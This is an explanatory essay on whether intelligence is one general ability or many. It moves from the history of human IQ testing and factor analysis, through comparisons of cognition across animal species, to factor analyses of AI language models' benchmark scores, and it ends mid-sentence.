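School exams test what pupils have learned. Psychologists have also tried to rank people by ability itself, and the test scores they collected are the main evidence on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many.

### From Galton to the US Army

In the late nineteenth century, the English scientist Francis Galton was the first person to try to measure intelligence. He reasoned that knowledge enters the mind through the senses and that clever people should therefore have sharp senses, so he tested people's eyesight, hearing and reaction time.

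The French psychologist Alfred Binet thought the senses mattered little to intelligence, since Helen Keller was blind and deaf and very intelligent. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, described a test of judgement to identify children whose abilities were behind those of others their age. Its tasks ranged from following a lighted match with the eyes, to telling chocolate from wood, to things an average child could do. An examiner worked out how many years a child was ahead or behind. Binet expected some people to game the test, and warned that parents who wanted a free place in an institution might even teach a child to fail.

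Binet also wrote that his scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because intellectual qualities cannot be laid against each other and compared as lengths can. He thought the scale only ranked children, though he considered a ranking as good as a measurement for practical purposes. He described a child's present state and declined to predict whether it would improve.

Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, explains how a ranking can be real without being a quantity. One prison can be more secure than another, but the difference may be a wall at one level and better guards at the next, which are not amounts of the same thing. Binet seems to have thought of intelligence this way. The American psychologist Lewis Terman, who turned Binet's scale into the Stanford–Binet test, underlined the passage in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

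Modern testers convert raw scores so that the population's results follow a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84% of people, and someone with 130 better than about 98%. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because of this conversion, which would turn any ranking into a normal curve.

Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey, brought Binet's scale to America. Goddard and Terman both believed that intelligence was mostly inherited and supported eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Goddard's assistants tested immigrants at Ellis Island, and the US Army tested about 1.7 million recruits during the First World War. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing*, a eugenicist might argue that children who did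 badly could never learn and should be put in institutions without schooling, while Binet was open to the possibility that education would develop their abilities. A low score alone supports neither view, because it only compares a child with others at the time of the test.

### Spearman's correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the theory of a single general ability. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he compared the marks of boys at a preparatory school in four subjects with their musical ability and how finely they could tell two notes apart. He tabulated the correlations between these abilities, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

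| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation was positive, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Musical ability even correlated more strongly with classics than with telling notes apart. Spearman concluded that all intellectual work draws on one common "function (or group of functions)", later known as *g*, and that each kind also needs its own specific ability.

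Spearman's evidence was thin. The correlations with pitch came from 22 boys who took music lessons. At a village school he tested 24 children and found an average correlation of 0.38 between their senses and their intelligence. Adjusting for measurement error raised this to roughly 1, and he concluded that the senses and the intellect share exactly the same general ability. A group of 24 is too small to support such an exact claim. In another group, adjusting for age and measurement error changed the correlation from −0.25 to +0.41.

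The positive manifold has held up much better. Psychologists have since found it in many kinds of tests and many populations. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), general factors drawn from different collections of tests correlate above 0.95, so a person's estimated g depends little on which broad collection a psychologist uses.

### How factor analysis works

*Factor analysis* explains many correlated scores with a few dimensions that nobody observes directly. Suppose four tests depend on one general ability and have nothing else in common. Each test's *loading* is its correlation with that ability. In this example, the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings.

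| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.30 |

A psychologist starts with the correlations and has to work backwards. If a single factor is responsible, pairing off the four tests in different ways must give the same product:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the products must be equal. Spearman used this check, known as the *tetrad* test. In his own table, the four school subjects give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal. The psychologist can also recover the loadings. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, 0.8.

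The squared loading is the share of a test's variation that is shared with the general factor. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of about 44%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40–60% as typical of real intelligence tests. Much of the variation is therefore unrelated to the general factor. If scores are normally distributed and a memory test has a loading of 0.5, the person with less general ability has the better memory score in a third of randomly chosen pairs.

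### The same correlations without a general ability

A general ability would produce matching tetrads, but other causes can produce them too. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent decades arguing this point. He imagined that the mind contains a great many small elements, which he called *bonds*, such as habits, inherited traits and pieces of knowledge. Each test uses some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they happen to share some.

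Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, which vary independently from person to person. Vocabulary uses a random 64% of them, arithmetic 49%, puzzles 36% and memory 25%. Vocabulary and arithmetic then share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 bonds, and their correlation is

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

The other five correlations are also exactly those in the table above, so the tetrads match. *Measuring mental capacity* confirms that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, though they describe very different brains.

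Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson was wrong to credit the pattern to chance, because the result depends on how many bonds each test uses, and Thomson assumed those numbers. That criticism is fair. Tredoux also argues that the bonds are just general intelligence cut into pieces, since any of them can help with any test. This is less convincing, because two people with equally good totals could be strong in quite different bonds, while having the same g means having the same amount of one thing.

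Other critics cited findings that are hard for Thomson's theory to explain. Brain damage sometimes impairs one narrow ability, although overlapping bonds should spread the harm across several. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar but correlate only modestly. Many psychologists dropped the theory for such reasons, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that it is hard to dismiss, because nobody seems able to design a test that uses only one mental process.

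*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes a different explanation, called *mutualism*, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a better memory learns better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The paper compares the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also tend to have more plants and fish because all three support one another.

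In their model, ability i has a level xᵢ that grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every K independently, with an average of 3, and set every M to 0.05. The simulation contained no general ability, yet the final scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor described them well.

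With these values, the equation gives each ability a final level of (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen K) / 1.05. Someone whose K is 3 for every ability reaches 12 in all of them. If only the K for memory rises to 4, memory reaches 13.14 and each of the other fifteen abilities rises to 12.19. A small advantage in one ability spreads to the rest, so one person may do well on every test mainly because of memory and another mainly because of language.

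The pattern survived when about a fifth of the links were harmful instead of helpful. A simulation shows only that mutualism could produce the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues also note that test scores before the age of three hardly predict scores at 18, which fits their model, in which final levels do not depend on starting levels. But tests for babies may measure different abilities from tests for adults.

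These explanations have different implications for making people more intelligent. If g is one underlying ability, practising vocabulary improves vocabulary but not g. Under Thomson's theory, strengthening a bond helps with every test that uses it. In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit on memory before growth is complete improves every other ability by a sixth as much as it improves memory. All three theories can fit the same correlations, so researchers need to change an ability or follow people over time to tell them apart.

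### Thurstone and the hierarchy of abilities

Spearman had already noticed that closely related subjects share something extra. Latin translation and Latin grammar, for example, had more in common than their link with French could explain. In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone built a rival theory around such groups. According to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, Thurstone proposed seven separate factors and rejected g, but later accepted it as a higher-level factor.

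Thurstone could do without g because the same correlations can be described in several ways. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and that each verbal test correlates at 0.3 with each spatial one. One psychologist could explain this by a general ability, a verbal ability and a spatial ability, all independent. Another could leave out the general ability and use verbal and spatial abilities that correlate at 0.5. Both descriptions reproduce every correlation exactly. But the second psychologist still has to explain the 0.5, and one way is to add a general factor that both abilities depend on.

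The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed many earlier studies and in 1993 arranged the results in three levels. Combined with work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, this became the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory*. *Beyond Simple Averaging* describes its current form, with g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. For example, finding the next shape in a series tests induction, a narrow ability within the broad ability of *fluid reasoning*, or solving unfamiliar problems. Another broad ability covers acquired knowledge.

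The hierarchy suits both sides, since it keeps g and gives each person a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Fluid reasoning usually has a high loading on g, and processing speed a lower one. Psychologists still disagree about how the levels connect. In the usual version, g affects test scores only through the broad abilities. In a *bifactor* model, which fits better in more than 90% of comparisons, g affects the scores directly. But a better fit is not strong evidence about causes, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. As *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out, the theory describes how abilities group together but does not explain why.

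### What test scores predict

Scores on g are of interest mainly because they are associated with school achievement, income, job performance, health and length of life. For many years, psychologists put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered this figure to 0.31. The older estimate started from an observed correlation of 0.28 in studies of an American government test. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' performance ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for *range restriction* raised it to 0.51. If an employer hires only applicants with high scores, scores vary less among those hired than among all applicants, which lowers the observed correlation.

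But in these studies employers had not used the test to choose anybody. Researchers mostly tested people who already had the job, and a large correction would be right only if the employers' own methods had picked nearly the same people as the test would have. Sackett and colleagues calculate that those methods would have needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the test, but the highest they could find for other common methods was about 0.50. So they dropped the correction and averaged the results with those of later American and European studies.

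If test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.51, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen people would do the job better about 67% of the time, assuming normal distributions. With a correlation of 0.31, this falls to about 60%. The tests remain useful, but structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now rank first. However, *Response to Speculations About Concurrent Validities in Selection* defends corrections for range restriction in studies of existing employees and denies that the true correlation is much lower than psychologists had thought.

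The strength of the correlation between test scores and job performance matters to employers, but it cannot be used to infer what g is. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a factor that causes test scores from one that is only a consequence of them. A weighted average of separate abilities can predict job performance well if the job needs many of those abilities. In the mutualism simulation too, a person's average score would be informative, even though no single ability produces it.

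### Gould's charge and Gardner's alternative

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the belief that people's worth follows from "intelligence as a single quantity" (quoted in Schools Wikipedia's *The Mismeasure of Man*, 2007). He accused psychologists of *reification*, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis produces a general factor (*g*) from any set of positively correlated measurements, including measurements of lakes, so finding one does not show that it corresponds to anything in the brain. Gould also argued that *g* could not be a real thing if Thurstone could make it disappear by describing the same data differently.

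In *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The mismeasure of man (1981)*, Carroll (1995) replied that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis. Thurstone's method removes g from the first level but leaves correlations between abilities, and factoring those correlations produces a general factor at the next level. He added that a scientist may propose an unobserved cause and test it without mistaking it for an established fact, as biologists did with the gene.

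Gould's critics also accused him of inventing opponents. Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), a hostile account, mentions that the psychologist Arthur Jensen complained that Gould argued against views no intelligence researcher held. Jensen, a leading defender of g, did sometimes write that g might not be a single process. But van der Maas and colleagues have the impression that most psychologists who study individual differences believe g is more than a statistical construct. Gould was therefore reasonable to warn against inferring a cause from a factor. His argument from Thurstone was weaker, because anyone who removes g from the description still has to explain why the abilities correlate.

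The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the single scale. In 1983 he proposed several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones, and he later extended the list to eight. His evidence included people who have one remarkable ability but are otherwise ordinary or impaired, and cases where brain damage destroys one ability and spares others. Such cases show that a person can be much better at one thing than at others, but abilities can still correlate positively across the population. For example, Binet knew a girl with an exceptional memory and very poor judgement, yet memory scores correlate with reasoning scores.

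*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes Gardner's theory as still disputed because it has little empirical support. The positive manifold also counts against fully independent intelligences. Even musical ability, one of Gardner's intelligences, correlated with every school subject in Spearman's small group of boys. Van der Maas and colleagues can produce independent intelligences in their model by removing the links between groups of abilities, but scores from different groups then stop correlating, unlike real test scores.

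The dispute also depends on what counts as intelligence. A psychologist who excludes dancing because it correlates poorly with other tests cannot then cite the correlations among the remaining tests as proof that all human abilities are correlated. The evidence for g covers the wide range of mental tasks that psychologists test, but not every skill.

### Genes, brains and growing children

Researchers can now also look for causes outside the test scores. *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* analysed DNA and found a general genetic dimension across different cognitive tests, as well as genetic variants linked to particular abilities. This makes it unlikely that the correlations are only a product of schooling or familiarity with tests. It does not prove that one biological process underlies g, because in the mutualism simulation a gene that raised only the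 limit on memory would eventually have some effect on every ability.

Brain scans show a similar pattern. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* studied nearly 39,000 people and found that those with higher general ability tended to have more fibre connections between many brain regions. The strongest associations approached 0.3, about the same as for brain size. An association of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variation in general ability. The results so far fit many small influences better than one dominant cause, although researchers could still discover a property of the whole brain that links them.

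*Beyond Structure and Change* found that g describes differences in children's attainment well, but does not by itself account for the pattern of changes within each child as abilities develop. The results did not fully support simple mutualism either. How strongly mental processes affected each other depended on the child and the stage of development, and the processes that mattered most changed with age.

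### What correlations among people can establish

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others, which is strong evidence that human abilities are related. These correlations justify using one number as a rough summary of a person's mental abilities, and that number predicts some things that matter outside the test. But the correlations do not make IQ an interval scale, and they do not show whether g, the general factor, is a cause of the scores or an average of them.

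Correlations between test scores describe differences between people, and may not hold when one person changes. When Chicago's schools came under pressure to raise Iowa test scores, those scores rose, but younger pupils' scores on the state exam did not rise with them, even though pupils who did well on one exam presumably did well on the other.

Factor analysis cannot detect what everyone has in common. Nearly all adults can speak, so the basic capacity for language contributes almost nothing to the correlations among their scores, however much it contributes to human intelligence. A general factor among people therefore provides little information about how people differ from other animals or from machines.

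A scale that works within one group can fail outside it. People with longer arms usually have longer legs, so a single factor for limb length ranks people fairly well. A gibbon's arms are much longer than its legs, so whether it has longer limbs than a small child may depend on which limbs we measure. If researchers found the same strong correlation among gibbons, they would have a useful scale for each species, but still no way to place both on a single scale. The same applies to intelligence, so the general factor that researchers have reported in mice does not put mice and people on one scale.

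## Comparisons of intelligence between animal species

Scholars ranked animals long before anyone tested them. Aristotle proposed a *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, running from lower beings to higher ones. According to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin*, the sixteenth-century Chinese physician Li Shizhen similarly ordered the animal kingdom from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans, "from humble to noble".

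After Darwin, psychologists turned the ladder into a scale of intelligence. *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology* describes an American book of 1878 in which John Bascom traced the "growth and grades of intelligence" through the animal kingdom. The British naturalist George Romanes believed in the same kind of scale, and *Early comparative psychology* finds the idea in most of the field until about the 1930s. As late as 1965, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman was describing which abilities appear first "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

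William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that living species form a branching tree, not a series. Dewey's psychology textbook illustrates this with a rat, a cat, a monkey and a human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. Each species has evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect a clever rat to think like a cat.

This objection refutes the ladder as an account of ancestry, but we can rank species that aren't descended from one another, just as we can rank cousins by height. Greenberg, in a reply to Hodos and Campbell, defended a modified ladder made of successive levels of complexity. Researchers have to measure animals' abilities to learn whether those abilities fall into such levels, because the evolutionary tree doesn't settle the question.

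### The hypothesis that vertebrates do not differ

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had shown any non-human species to be more intelligent than another. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote his claim that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates". Macphail thought that intelligent behaviour in animals consists mainly of forming associations, that all vertebrates do this with the same general mechanisms, and that humans differ because only they have a special capacity for language.

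Macphail's argument relied on what he called *contextual variables*. Suppose a rat learns which of two coloured panels delivers food and a goldfish does not. The rat may be more intelligent, but it may also be hungrier or better at pressing panels, or the goldfish may see the colours poorly. As *Arthropod Intelligence?* explains, Macphail held that such variables could account for all the reported gaps between species.

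Other researchers mostly disliked Macphail's hypothesis, and two called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". But it was hard to refute, because if a goldfish still fails a task when the experimenter offers better food or brighter panels, Macphail can suggest another variable. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) concedes that for this reason it may be impossible to prove him wrong, and finds his view less implausible than it first appears.

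One way round the problem is to compare how each species does on two tasks. Non-human primates learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature decides the category, but pigeons don't. Poor eyesight or lack of appetite should slow a pigeon down on both kinds of task, so contextual factors like these are a less convincing explanation for the difference. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, also argue from work on birds that species do differ, and that some intelligent behaviour involves more than association. Such evidence counts against Macphail's hypothesis, but it doesn't justify ranking species on one scale, because an ability that monkeys have and pigeons lack doesn't make monkeys better at everything else.

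### Children and apes on the same tasks

The best-known comparison of humans with other apes, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence. In the study, 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half attempted the same 16 tasks. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

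On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both correct about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. These percentages can't be read as ratios of ability, because guessing could get a third or a half of the answers right on some tasks but wasn't possible on others. Even so, the children's lead over the apes was much larger on the social tasks than on the physical ones.

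Chimpanzees and children had equal averages on the physical half of the battery, but each species did better on some of the tasks. Chimpanzees did better at following a reward when its container changed places, adding quantities and using a stick to fetch something. Children did better at following an object moved out of sight and at three tasks about cause and effect.

An adult human would presumably beat a chimpanzee at almost all of these tasks, so a study of adults might have looked like good evidence for general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues argue that children's early social skills let them learn language, mathematics and the use of tools from the people around them. This would mean that adults' broad superiority develops from a narrower early advantage in social skills.

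*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that researchers rarely match the samples or testing conditions when they compare apes with children, and likens this to the early US Army intelligence tests, whose examiners failed to standardise conditions between groups. In this experiment, humans tested both groups, so only the children dealt with their own species. The children also had a parent in the room, while the apes were sometimes tested through a mesh panel. These differences should handicap the apes most on the social tasks, which is where they did badly. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, so humans were familiar to them, but the size of the gap on the social tasks remains uncertain.

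Later experiments give some support to the objection. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes tests that record where chimpanzees look instead of asking them to communicate with a person. The chimpanzees looked in anticipation towards the place where someone falsely believed an object was, even though they knew it was gone. Many researchers had thought that tracking false beliefs was a uniquely human social skill.

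Results from the Primate Cognition Test Battery also don't fit easily with the expectation that apes outrank monkeys and mammals outrank birds. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for ravens.

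### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues made a much wider comparison, testing 567 animals from 36 species on only two tasks. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes and criticises the experiment. In the first task, an animal learned that food was always in one place and then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. Searching in the old place counted as a failure of self-control. In the second, the animal learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and an animal that reached straight for the visible food hit the cylinder's wall.

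Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted performance better than anything else the researchers tried. Social group size was a poor predictor. Species with more varied diets also tended to do better, particularly among the primates. A single brain measure that predicts performance in 36 species is the sort of result that would revive the idea of ranking species on one scale of intelligence.

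The correlation between self-control and brain size has not held up well outside the primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, finds that it was significant for monkeys and apes but not for other mammals. Only monkeys and apes scored significantly above chance on the first task, where a random choice is right a third of the time. But the analysis had only three species of bird and one of rodent, so the lack of a significant result for other animals is weak evidence that they lack self-control.

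Researchers have since tested more birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds performed like great apes, although their brains are a small fraction of the size. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small treat now for a better one later, yet they do badly with the transparent cylinder. The title of the parrot experiment states the unresolved question, *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* If stopping a movement and waiting for a reward are separate abilities, even "self-control" may be too broad to measure on one scale.

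### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The chimpanzee Ayumu became famous for beating university students at a memory game. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen, and after 210 milliseconds white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals, and he succeeded about 79% of the time. Inoue and Matsuzawa published the result in 2007. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, they tested three pairs of mother and young chimpanzees against nine students, and none of the students scored close to Ayumu.

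The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised the numeral memory task, but the students he was compared with had not. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched his accuracy after training. This removes the original evidence for a difference between the species at five numerals, but it doesn't show that they are equal, since they might still differ on longer lists.

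For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put the game online and recorded about 16,500 attempts by some 170 players. Sixty-six players came within 5% of the chimpanzee Ayumu's score on five numerals. Some of them were probably lucky, because the typical player made only 24 attempts. The online game was also easier, because its numerals always ran consecutively from 1, while Ayumu saw a random selection. People still did poorly with nine numerals, getting them all right in only 75 of 2,347 attempts at the shortest exposure. The best player managed 18%, while chimpanzees have reportedly reached about 80% with eight numerals. So a young chimpanzee may well have a better memory than a person for a briefly glimpsed scene.

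Tests of other kinds of memory rank species differently. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews experiments on working memory, which holds information while the mind uses it. It estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items, like a child of four or five, and uses a figure of seven for human adults. But The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports a test in which chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. No single one of these tasks is enough to place chimpanzees on a scale of memory.

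### Why a fair task is hard to design

An animal may fail a test because it has never seen glass and finds a transparent cylinder strange, cannot grip a lever, dislikes being alone, or relies on smell when the experimenter has hidden all the smells. Success is therefore more informative than failure. A crow that fails might succeed with a different apparatus, but solving the problem shows that it has the ability, unless it used a trick such as watching the experimenter's eyes.

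The same apparatus can suit one species better than another, so experimenters adapt the task, for example by letting a bird choose with its beak where an ape would use a finger. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* mentions minor adaptations of this kind when Herrmann's battery was extended to ten more primate species. Each change makes the task fairer but the scores harder to compare, because the versions may not be equally difficult and any difference in scores might come from the change. In human testing, translating a vocabulary test into another language creates a milder form of the same problem.

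Careful experimenters can reduce the uncertainty by training every animal until it handles the apparatus well, varying the reward, and checking that the animals can see what the task requires. They can also look for a pattern across tasks, as in the comparison of primates and pigeons, instead of relying on a single total score. These methods work best for claims about a particular ability. An overall ranking would need fair tasks for every ability in every species.

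### General factors in animals

Some researchers think that animals have a general intelligence like the one psychologists infer from human test scores. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review factor analyses and conclude that the results are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They define general intelligence as reasoning and flexible behaviour, and want independent evidence that the statistical factor measures it. They find growing evidence of this in studies of rodents, but little in studies of primates or birds.

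The alternative to general intelligence is a mind made of specialised parts. A food-storing bird, for example, has an excellent memory for its hiding places, but this doesn't help it with other problems. The two kinds of mind can be hard to tell apart, because a skill that an animal learned slowly may become as quick and automatic as an instinct. Burkart and colleagues suggest checking whether skills vary between genetically similar groups. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, for instance, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not, so the difference must come from learning.

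Critics of the review doubt that the correlations are enough to establish general intelligence in animals. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, make a similar objection and also worry about ranking species by ability. *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) criticises the review for relying too heavily on mammals. The first two objections repeat the dispute about the human general factor, which correlations alone could not settle either.

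A general factor within each species does not provide a scale for comparing the species, just as with the limbs of people and gibbons. Test scores that correlate positively within each species can even correlate negatively across species. In this invented example, three animals from each of two species take a memory test and a problem-solving test.

| Animal | Memory | Problem-solving |
| --- | --- | --- |
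| Species X, first | 70 | 30 |
| Species X, second | 80 | 40 |
| Species X, third | 90 | 50 |
| Species Y, first | 30 | 70 |
| Species Y, second | 40 | 80 |
| Species Y, third | 50 | 90 |

Within each species the two abilities correlate perfectly, so one number ranks the three animals without losing information. Across all six animals, however, the correlation is −0.71. The average member of X has the better memory and the average member of Y is the better problem-solver, so which species ranks higher depends on the weights. Correlations in real data can reverse in the same way. Species with more varied diets tended to do better at MacLean's tasks, but *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* reports that among common pheasants the poor performers had the more varied diets.

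Ranking species on a single scale of intelligence requires that their average scores on different tests correlate, and there is evidence of this for primates. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared a ranking of non-human primates' cognitive ability, drawn from earlier experiments, with several measures of brain size. They found that overall brain size predicted the ranking better than brain size corrected for body size. In *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014) argue that primate species differ mainly on one general factor. They call this factor G when it describes differences between species and g when it describes differences within one.

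This is the right kind of evidence, and it makes a rough scale for primates plausible, but it comes from a small part of the evolutionary tree. Related species also aren't fully independent cases. If one ancestor of the great apes had a good memory and also solved problems well, all its descendants may do both, and a researcher who counts each of them separately will overestimate how closely the two abilities are linked. Fernandes and colleagues used statistical methods that account for shared ancestry. No statistical method can make up for leaving out tasks, though, and Herrmann and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that the only previous meta-analysis of primate experiments had included no social tasks and no humans.

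Deaner was cautious about the brain-size result. He told Grand Valley State University that his team lacked data on enough species to settle how far to correct for body size, but that some correction was probably necessary. Without one, elephants and whales should be cleverer than people because their brains are larger, and crows should be less clever than they are because their brains are small. A correction that lowers the elephant's predicted intelligence and raises the crow's might fix this, but researchers would need to choose it before seeing the scores. They would also need tasks that an elephant, a whale and a crow could all attempt on fair terms.

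## Test scores of AI models and the single capability index

It is hard to give an elephant, a whale and a crow the same test, but easy to give two chatbots identical questions. AI researchers do this with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, and have now tested thousands of models on the same ones. They can therefore ask, as Spearman did about schoolboys, whether those that do well on one test also do well on the others.

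### A stronger general factor than in people

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used scores on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The tests covered general knowledge, reading, maths and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, which is also more than usual in people.

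Part of this difference comes from the tests. Psychologists keep tests for humans short because people get tired. Shorter tests give noisier scores, which lowers the correlations. A typical test in this study had about 300 questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The 12 tests were also more alike than the parts of a full intelligence test. None tested spatial ability, and the three measures of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so similar content is probably not the whole explanation.

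Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory below the general factor. That model failed because some of its estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. A model with only one factor also fitted poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. They call the main factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. The correlations look the same whether an AI model answers a history question by reasoning about it or because its training text contained the answer.

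### Counting the factors

Studies have found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the ability to predict the next piece of text. Kearns found five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), among the 19 kinds of task in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Zhu found one in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), using a sample of 96 *configurations*, each a recent model at one setting for how much it reasons. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found one.

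| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 1, but with a poor fit |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which to keep. A statistician can break the scores down into components, each with an *eigenvalue* that measures how much variation it carries. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so in Zhu's 12 tests the first component's eigenvalue of 9.53 was 79% of the total. An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it carries more variation than a single test. A stricter rule, *parallel analysis*, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues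 exceed those from the random data. The two rules can give different results for the same scores. For a set of six benchmarks and nine models, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a second eigenvalue of 1.49. The old rule would keep this component, but parallel analysis rejects it because random data can produce eigenvalues of up to about 1.92.

Different rules cannot explain the whole table, because all the studies except that of Burnell and colleagues used parallel analysis. The choice of tests also matters. Sha and Zhao measured the breadth of 22 benchmarks by their *effective dimensionality*, which is

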